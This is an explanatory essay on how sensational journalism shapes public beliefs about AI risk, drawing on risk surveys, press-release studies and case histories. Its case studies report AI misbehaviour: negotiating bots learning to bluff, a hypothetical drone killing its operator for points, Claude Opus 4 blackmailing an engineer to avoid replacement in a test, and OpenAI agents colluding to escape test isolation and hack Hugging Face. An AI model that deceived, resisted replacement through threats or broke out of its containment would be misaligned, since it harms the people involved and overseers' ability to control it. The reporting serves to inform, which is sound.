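# How Sensational Technology Journalism Affects Public and Policymaker Beliefs About AI Risk

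## What counts as hype, and when does coverage distort belief?

Sensational technology journalism is news coverage that dramatises a technical result, a product or a danger to catch attention. Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted plenty of it since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, two open letters about the dangers of AI drew many signatures and much publicity, and governments began work on regulation. Most voters and legislators do not read AI research, so they learn about AI's dangers largely from the news.

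Frightening coverage can make a reader's beliefs about AI risk more or less accurate, depending on what the reader believed beforehand and how dangerous AI really is. Researchers disagree very widely about the danger. Critics of the coverage often assume that frightened readers have been misled, which may be true, though the fear alone doesn't show that they were.

### Hype and its relatives

Hype is presentation that makes a result, a product or a danger seem larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Suppose a company announces that its software beats doctors at finding tumours, but has tested it only on old scans from a single hospital. The announcement is hype even if the software later turns out to be excellent, because the evidence at the time did not support the claim.

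Academic definitions of hype usually cover only optimistic claims. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as over-promising about the future, and *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a paper about quantum computing, defines it as optimistic coverage meant to excite non-experts. The physics paper also offers a useful scale, from uncertain but well-founded predictions, through conjecture, to the absurd, which applies equally well to threats and promises. Hype also comes from outside journalism. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, gives AI researchers a major role in starting and spreading inflated claims.

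Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers advertise, applies the term to emotion-recognition software. A critic who warns that employers will soon read their workers' feelings through a webcam has accepted the seller's main claim, that the software can read feelings. Workers may have more to fear from software that guesses wrong. A warning stops being criti-hype if AI systems later acquire the ability it describes, and they have acquired many new abilities since 2021.

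A pseudo-technical claim uses scientific vocabulary but lacks the content anyone would need to check it. An invented example is "The model's neural frequencies have reached the level of human awareness." This sounds like a measurement, but nobody has defined a neural frequency for a chatbot or the level at which awareness would begin.

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which shapes how readers interpret it. Even an accurate story can have a strong frame. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. A reporter could truthfully write that 68% of them thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Another could also truthfully write that between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's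 wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the classic line that the press often fails to change its readers' opinions but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". After a month of front-page stories about faked videos, more people will mention faked videos when a pollster asks what worries them about AI. The topic has gained salience, meaning that it comes to mind more readily, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

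It also matters which kind of danger a story describes. Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Present harms are the damage AI already does or could soon do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Some disasters would fall between the two, killing a great many people without ending humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A headline that reported this as a 10% chance of extinction would be badly wrong, because an outcome can meet that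 threshold while killing only a tiny fraction of the world's roughly eight billion people.

### Three conditions for distortion

Coverage distorts belief when it moves people away from what the best evidence supports. Anyone who makes that charge has to establish three things:

1. People met the coverage. An alarming article that nobody opened distorted nothing.
2. The coverage changed what they believed. Worried people may seek out worrying articles, and a week of using a chatbot at work can alarm someone who never reads the news, so it isn't enough to find that heavy readers are more afraid. A survey experiment gets round this problem, because researchers randomly choose who reads which text.
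3. The change took them further from the best evidence.

The story's accuracy is not on the list, because a sloppy, exaggerated article can move a complacent reader closer to the truth, and a careful one can mislead someone who only skims it. Calm coverage can also distort belief, though no one would call it sensational. If the evidence supports a 5% risk, a reader whose estimate falls from 5% to 0.1% after a reassuring column now has a less accurate belief.

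Two hypothetical readers show how to compare beliefs with the evidence. The benchmark is 5%, the median probability that AI researchers gave Grace and colleagues for AI wiping out humanity or permanently disempowering it. Anna starts at 1%, reads an alarming article and now believes 8%. She was 4 percentage points below the benchmark and is now 3 points above it, so the article left her closer to the experts' median. Ben starts at 5%, reads something similar and ends at 40%, which is 35 points above the benchmark. If the article caused the change, it distorted his belief.

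The general rule is simple. Call the old belief b, the new and higher belief a, and the benchmark m. The new belief is nearer to the benchmark exactly when

m > (a + b) / 2,

that is, when the benchmark lies above the midpoint of the move. Anna's midpoint is 4.5% and Ben's is 22.5%. The favourable verdict on Anna therefore hangs on half a percentage point, which is far more precision than any survey about the end of the world can offer.

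Other benchmarks vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting contest. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

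| Benchmark | Anna, from 1% to 8% | Ben, from 5% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (forecasting tournament) | error grows from 2 to 5 points | error grows from 2 to 37 points |
| 5% (AI researchers, median) | error shrinks from 4 to 3 points | error grows from 0 to 35 points |
| 16.2% (AI researchers, mean) | error shrinks from 15.2 to 8.2 points | error grows from 11.2 to 23.8 points |
| 25% (AI safety leaders, median) | error shrinks from 24 to 17 points | error shrinks from 20 to 15 points |

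With the tournament's figure, Anna's article distorted her belief after all. With the safety leaders' figure, Ben's article corrected his.

Whether Ben's estimate has become more accurate depends on how the error is measured. It is now further from the researchers' mean of 16.2% in percentage points, but closer as a ratio, because it used to be too low by a factor of 3.2 and is now too high by a factor of 2.5. Ratios arguably suit small probabilities better, since going from 0.1% to 1% is a bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 51%.

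### Whose number?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from early January 2024 reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question had covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the headlines omitted the second possibility and the disagreement among respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

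Scientific American's article, as its title suggests, disputes the survey as a guide to the danger. A common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers this fairly well in *FAQ*, a defence of the method. The team invited about 20,000 authors from leading AI venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15% replied. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Different versions of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%.

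So the figure probably reflects what AI researchers would have told a pollster in 2023. That doesn't show that they can forecast accurately, and Grace calls the answers rough estimates. Elsewhere in the same survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that people optimistic about the field are over-represented. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. A benchmark that moves so far in a year may be a poor standard for judging a reader's beliefs in late 2026.

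Individual experts' estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives more recent estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging such numbers would be meaningless because they have different deadlines and conditions, and some people count disempowerment while others count only extinction.

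Estimates of existential risk from AI depend largely on which experts are asked. The report on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warns that people who attend a summit on existential risk have mostly decided already that the risk deserves their time, though their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an even starker example. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject had a median estimate of around 50% before anyone spoke, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. In the forecasting tournament, by contrast, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave estimates roughly ten times lower than those of the AI specialists. It isn't obvious whether the specialists' greater knowledge of the technology or the superforecasters' greater skill at forecasting is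 the better guide to an event with no precedent.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. A journalist who reported the 10% as a new, independent estimate would be counting the old surveys twice.

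Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. On those figures, someone who reads an accurate story about surprisingly fast progress *should* become more worried.

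None of this can be settled yet by checking who was right. If humanity is still here and in charge in 2040, that will be roughly what people expected whether they put the risk of losing that position at 0.01%, 5% or even 40%, and if it isn't, there may be nobody left to check the estimates.

Comparing experts with the public on many questions gives a fuller picture than a single extinction number. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) presented 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public with 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time. *AI & Society* published the final version in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"). These ratings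 cannot be converted into percentage probabilities.

Judged against these experts, the public overrates the existential danger from AI and underrates some of the nearer dangers. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, but the experts' average rating was −76 and the public's was −20. The experts also thought it unlikely that humans would lose control of AI (−24), while the public thought it likely (+18). The experts gave higher ratings than the public to AI destroying many jobs (+57 to +46) and to AI controlling which messages people receive (+65 to +52).

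The benchmark is limited, however. Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each scenario. Most of the experts lived in Germany, and Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own networks, published email addresses and referrals. The researchers suggest that negative portrayals of AI may explain part of the public's pessimism, but they did not measure what participants had read or test whether it changed their minds.

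Forecasts of nearer dangers make better benchmarks because events will eventually test them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts, superforecasters and the public to estimate the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, which is close agreement for this subject. The public's estimate was 35%. A frightening article that raised a reader's estimate from 35% to 60% would bring it to within two points of the median expert's.

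## How does a research finding become a misleading story?

An inaccurate article can bring a reader closer to the experts' estimates, but only by luck. Many such articles start from sound research. Several people then retell it, each knowing less about the work than the last, and they leave out the details that kept the claim accurate.

An invented example shows how far a claim can travel before anyone makes something up:

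1. Researchers write a paper. In a simulated office, a chatbot hid a mistake from its supervisor in 12 of 100 trials, after they had told it to protect its record at all costs.
2. Their university issues a press release: "AI assistants may hide their mistakes, study finds". It mentions the simulation but leaves out the instruction.
3. A reporter with an hour to spare writes that AI assistants hide mistakes from their bosses. The "may" has gone, and the simulation comes up only in the ninth paragraph.
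4. A sub-editor, who has read the article but not the paper, adds the headline "Your AI assistant is lying to you".
5. An aggregator, meaning a website that rewrites other outlets' stories, turns this into "Experts sound alarm as AI caught lying to bosses". No expert has sounded an alarm.
6. Someone posts a screenshot of that headline on social media, next to a picture of a robot with red eyes. Few of the people who see it open the article.

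Attention is the reward at nearly every step. It helps universities compete for money and prestige, and it brings news sites advertising income. Checking a story takes time, and an aggregator that called the researchers might spend more on the call than the article earns. People who share a false headline get replies and are rarely blamed. Gorey (2019), in *Should we believe the hype?*, quotes the AI professor Barry O'Sullivan on how small changes add up when researchers "hype a little bit" and journalists "emphasise slightly differently".

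Research on journalism can also become a misleading story. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied how often writers describe AI in human terms. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers typically don't. But Digital Journal, covering the research, wrote that "too many journalists describe AI using human-like language". The researchers do think such language can mislead, so Digital Journal conveyed their warning more accurately than their finding.

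### Exaggeration before the journalist

The best evidence on where exaggeration starts comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 resulting news stories. The study checked the releases and stories for advice that went beyond the article's, claims of cause and effect based only on a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations.

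Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggerated claims, depending on the type of claim. When a release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't. Two follow-ups used much the same method. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, looked at releases from scientific journals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the same universities a few years later.

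| Source of releases and type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after such a release | News that exaggerated, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011: advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011: cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011: animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011: advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals, 2011: cause and effect | 21% | 80% | 26% |
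| Universities, 2014–15: advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15: cause and effect | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15: animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Journalists still add some exaggeration themselves. In the first study, 92 stories on cause and effect followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed one that wasn't exaggerated. At the rates above, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second were exaggerated. So roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, and the exaggeration in the other 30% came from somewhere other than the release.

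The pattern for cause and effect appeared each time, but the pattern for advice did not. In the 2014–15 sample, news stories exaggerated advice slightly more often when the press release had not, though the difference could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect a flaw in their measure. If a study links chocolate to better health and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, the measure counts the warning as exaggerated advice.

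All these studies judge accuracy against the journal article. They therefore count a press release as exaggerated if it makes a stronger claim than the paper, even if that claim is true, and they miss any exaggeration the release repeats from the paper. The studies are also observational, so they cannot establish that exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news. Press officers and reporters might independently overstate an exciting result, although reporters do rely heavily on press releases.

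Press officers don't deserve all the blame for this. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally help draft the releases and approve them. Their 2016 results complicate this, because journals exaggerated less than universities did, even though authors tend to have less say in journals' releases. Universities may be under more pressure to compete for attention.

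Exaggerating a press release may not make news coverage more likely. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of the releases that overstated cause and effect led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful advantage. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. But in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely as others to make the news.

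### Can a better press release produce better news?

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with a randomised trial. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 health press releases they were about to issue, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. In the first group, they suggested claims that matched the evidence, such as changing "wine raises cancer risk" to "wine may raise cancer risk" if the study had only observed drinkers. In the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. They suggested both changes in the third group and only a trivial wording change in the control group, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse the changes.

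The effect was small. When the researchers had suggested claims that better matched the evidence, 56% of the resulting headlines matched it, compared with 52% when they had not. The differences in the stories' opening sentences and in how many stories explained the limits of the evidence could have been due to chance. Headlines are perhaps the hardest part to influence, since sub-editors, who work one step further from the press release, usually write them.

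One reason for the weak result is that the press offices had already become more careful. Even without a suggestion, 82% of the main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, compared with 91% with one, so there was little left to change. When Adams and colleagues grouped the stories by what the releases finally contained, the gap was much larger: 60% of news headlines matched the evidence when the release headline did, and 32% when it didn't. But this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, because careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways.

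Caveats do not seem to deter journalists. Sumner and colleagues found that 63% of the 2011 university and journal releases with a caveat about cause and effect made the news, compared with 47% of those without one. Releases with a caveat about advice made the news less often than those without (48% compared with 56%), but the difference could be due to chance. The trial also found no clear loss of coverage.

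Getting the caveat into the news story is harder, because most stories leave it out even when the press release includes it. In the trial, 20% of stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the release had one, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not.

Press officers may have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after the 2014 study appeared, although other changes in those years could explain the drop.

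Applying these findings to AI requires some care. A health paper has usually been peer reviewed before a press office summarises it. An AI company often announces its own results in a blog post that serves as both the paper and the press release, and there may be no independent article to compare it with. If anything, this gives the source more influence over the story.

### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

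In June 2017 Facebook researchers published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on training chatbots to negotiate. Two chatbots had to divide a few objects between them, such as two books, a hat and three balls. Each had its own private values for the objects, which added up to 10, and both scored zero if they had not agreed after ten rounds.

The programs earned points for good deals but not for good English, and in some runs they drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the set-up to keep the programs using ordinary English.

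Boom Live's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces what happened next. On 14 July, the website Co.Design published an article on AI languages that quoted the researchers and explained that Facebook had chosen English. On 29 July, the Inquisitr took the odd dialogue from that article and compared it to Skynet, the network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to the Inquisitr the next day, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said the company had reportedly acted because "things got out of hand". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* collected viral headlines, including one that began "Facebook engineers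 panic, pull plug on AI".

The panic in these stories was invented, but it is less clear whether anyone shut anything down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) says that nobody shut down or killed an AI and that the researchers only fixed a bug. The journalist who wrote the Co.Design article told Boom Live that the researchers had probably stopped the program briefly to change it. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson explained that the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Even if "shut down" is half true, the stories gave a false reason for it, and that reason made them frightening.

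The viral version also left out a result more relevant to AI risk. The programs had learned to feign interest in an object they didn't value so that they could later "give it up" in exchange for one they did. This simple form of deception emerged from training for a high score. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found the false story circulating again four years later, often with pictures of scary robots.

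### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's online write-up, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator could veto each strike. In that account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. After the trainers penalised it for doing so, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

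The story spread worldwide in early June. Vice first reported in its headline that the drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test, a fair summary of what the society had published. Some social media posts did not mention that the test was simulated, so it seemed that a real person had died.

The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible. Because the error came from Hamilton himself, even journalists who quoted him accurately repeated it. They could have asked the Air Force before publishing, as the reporters who obtained the denial did.

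The reasoning behind the thought experiment is sound. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three out of ten strikes. Over ten sites, it scores 70 points with the operator and 100 without. A system that learns only from its score would therefore score higher by removing the operator unless the designers penalize that, and each penalty covers only the trick they thought of. Although the reported event never took place, readers who concluded from it that badly chosen rewards can make an AI system dangerous were right.

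### Claude and the blackmail test, 2025

Anthropic published a long safety document with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that the new system shared its values.

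Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure is therefore the blackmail rate in one contrived situation and doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails its users.

Many reporters explained in their articles that the scenario was fictional, but headlines often left this out. TechCrunch's headline described the model turning to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", which reads like an account of something that happened in Anthropic's offices. The BBC's was a little better because it made the blackmail conditional on telling the system that it would be removed. Both headlines described behaviour that did occur, but neither mentioned the fictional company, which would have signalled that no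 real engineer had been in danger of exposure.

Anthropic's researchers gave the model a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, and it produced the threat without being told to. Some people who tried to correct the coverage overcorrected by claiming that Anthropic had told the model to blackmail someone. In June 2025 Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies, and found that its competitors' models also blackmailed, some of them in most runs. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%), which makes it harder to dismiss the result as role-play. Headlines should mention both the test setting and the model's behaviour.

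### The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) explains that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking and had intended to keep the test isolated.

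Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) mentioned the test in its headline. Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) mentioned it in the article, where the agent "ran amok during a security test". Later rewrites were less precise. Moon's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (2026), a summary of a further Reuters report, left the test out of its headline. Hawkins' *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (2026) did the same, and also called Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, a rival, which hints at a commercial attack.

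A month later, the evaluation organisation METR published its own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. The alarming early reports had understated this number, describing a single agent trying to steal the answers to its test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

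METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked at about one week of activity. To read the enormous records, they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what the company intended, but not if it meant the model had malicious goals of its own. METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view, because the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack fell outside their tasks and joined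 it anyway. Woodward spoke a day after the disclosure and could not have known this.

The "going rogue" stories were mostly right if readers took the phrase in Hobbhahn's sense, but they misled readers who imagined a machine that had turned against humanity. The damage known at the time was also modest. Hugging Face had reported access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

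### Should reporters write that an AI "wants" something?

Two months after the break-in, the Associated Press (AP) Stylebook, a guide that many newsrooms follow, warned writers against anthropomorphism, or describing machines as if they had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, quotes the Stylebook's 23 September post: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." The AP wants reporters to instead explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

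Much of this was old advice. *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (Rand and Hendrix, 2023) covered the AP's new chapter on AI in August 2023. Meir's summary for the AP, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, advised journalists to avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. The earlier entry in AP Stylebook's *AI* denied only that the systems have "thoughts or feelings", and acknowledged that they can seem to have them. The 2026 post made a bolder claim by also denying that they want or understand.

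The main argument for the rule is accountability. The sentence "The agent went rogue" leaves out the company that chose the test, loosened the safeguards and failed to contain the result. In her Columbia Journalism Review column, *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli argues that reporters borrow this language from AI companies and so help to hide the human design behind the failures. Brookings similarly criticizes headlines in which AI systems "lie" or "scheme", and notes that some legislation now describes tools that "make" decisions. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, adds that human terms can exaggerate the threat.

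In an account of the Hugging Face affair, for example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the language "dangerously misleading", but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things.

Plain comparisons can mislead too. Navaroli likens the agents to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. The comparison gives readers little idea that hundreds of agents took part in an attack on another company over several days.

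Several of the people who quickly objected to the AP's post work for AI companies and have an interest in how the public sees their products. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, observed that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further and argued that systems able to solve famous mathematical problems clearly think. Ball's claim depends on what thinking is, but a reporter can accept Shevlin's point without answering that question.

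The words "goal" and "deceive" are useful because they describe a pattern that a list of outputs would miss. Facebook's negotiating program asked for a ball that was worth nothing to it, then gave up the ball in return for a hat. A reporter could avoid mental verbs by describing each message separately, but the reader would have to work out that the first request was a bluff. "The program deceived its partner" makes the bluff clear. It also lets the reader predict what the program will do with different objects, which the list of messages does not.

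Researchers can also test the claim by checking whether the program's messages misrepresented its values, whether this raised its score, and whether it stopped bluffing when that no longer helped its score. None of these checks assumes that the program has feelings. The sentence "Facebook's engineers' creation grew cunning and resentful" would need evidence of an inner life, which the experiment did not provide.

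Even careful investigators find words for mental states hard to avoid. METR writes that agents "believed" things about how OpenAI would score them, and some of those beliefs were wrong. Without that word, it would be difficult to explain why the agents took precautions against a check that did not exist. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) want writers to describe what people build and use systems to do, but concede that their alternatives can be clunky and longer. In a ten-word headline, the longer phrase may leave no room to say that the events took place in a test.

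The worry about accountability is reasonable, but naming the company addresses it better than banning the verb. The ten-word sentence "OpenAI's agents hacked another company after escaping a security test" gives the agents an active verb, mentions the test and makes clear whose agents they were.

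## Does news coverage of AI exaggerate, and in which direction?

A few famous bad stories don't show how often the news exaggerates. To study ordinary coverage, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect many articles and code each one by the same rules for features such as its tone, its topics or the people it quotes. These studies suggest that AI coverage before ChatGPT was mostly favourable and focused on business, and that warnings often became more prominent afterwards. Only a small part of the coverage is about extinction. None of the studies described below checked stories against the evidence behind them, so none measured exaggeration itself.

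Critics disagree about the direction of the error. Some say reporters repeat companies' claims, some say they sensationalise doom, and some say they understate what AI can do. The first two complaints can both be true of criti-hype, which turns a company's boasts into warnings.

### Company claims

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry, including running shoes and sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources and academics about 17%.

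The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) misreported industry's share of sources as a share of articles, stating that a third of the articles "were based on industry sources". The two shares can differ. If three articles each quote a different executive, academic and customer, industry supplies a third of the sources but is quoted in all three articles.

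According to the study, outlets often amplified self-interested claims, presenting AI as a good answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery without asking whether something else would work better. This is more serious than quoting a company about its own product, which isn't exaggeration.

Nielsen makes the same complaint about coverage more widely in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, citing a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published since 2020 and reached a similar conclusion, but also found that criticism grew as more people used the technology. The two reviews probably cover many of the same studies, so the second only partly confirms the first.

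*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in three US newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether it contained hype (grandiose hopes) or disappointment (complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises). Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. The hype usually took up a sentence or two and was connected to someone in the industry with a stake in the product.

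| Articles (number) | Mostly costs | Neither dominant | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* (48) | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| *New York Times* (60) | 43% | 18% | 38% |
| *Wall Street Journal* (100) | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| All three (208) | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the product (52) | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Quoting people with a stake and others (115) | 32% | 22% | 46% |
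| Quoting only others, or nobody (41) | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Overall, more articles stress AI's benefits than its costs, but only because of the *Wall Street Journal*, a business paper that supplied nearly half the articles. In the other papers, 46% of articles stress costs and 34% stress benefits. Whether a study finds that "the media" favor AI can therefore depend on which newspapers the researchers chose.

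The bottom half of the table supports the complaint about company claims, because articles were far more favourable when everyone they quoted had a stake in the product. This includes university researchers describing their own inventions. But the topic may explain part of the gap, since a reporter is probably more likely to call a product's developers for a story about a new hospital scanner than for one about a wrongful arrest.

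Reporters can also push back without quoting a critic. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still stressed downsides, usually because the journalist raised the objections. In the *Wall Street Journal*, only 7% did.

These newspapers rarely use hype rhetoric, but they could still be repeating company claims. The sentence "The software finds 95% of tumours" contains no superlatives, but a reporter may have copied it from the manufacturer without checking it.

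João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers did not simply amplify hype. All three reported struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared the technology to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain, which the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability".

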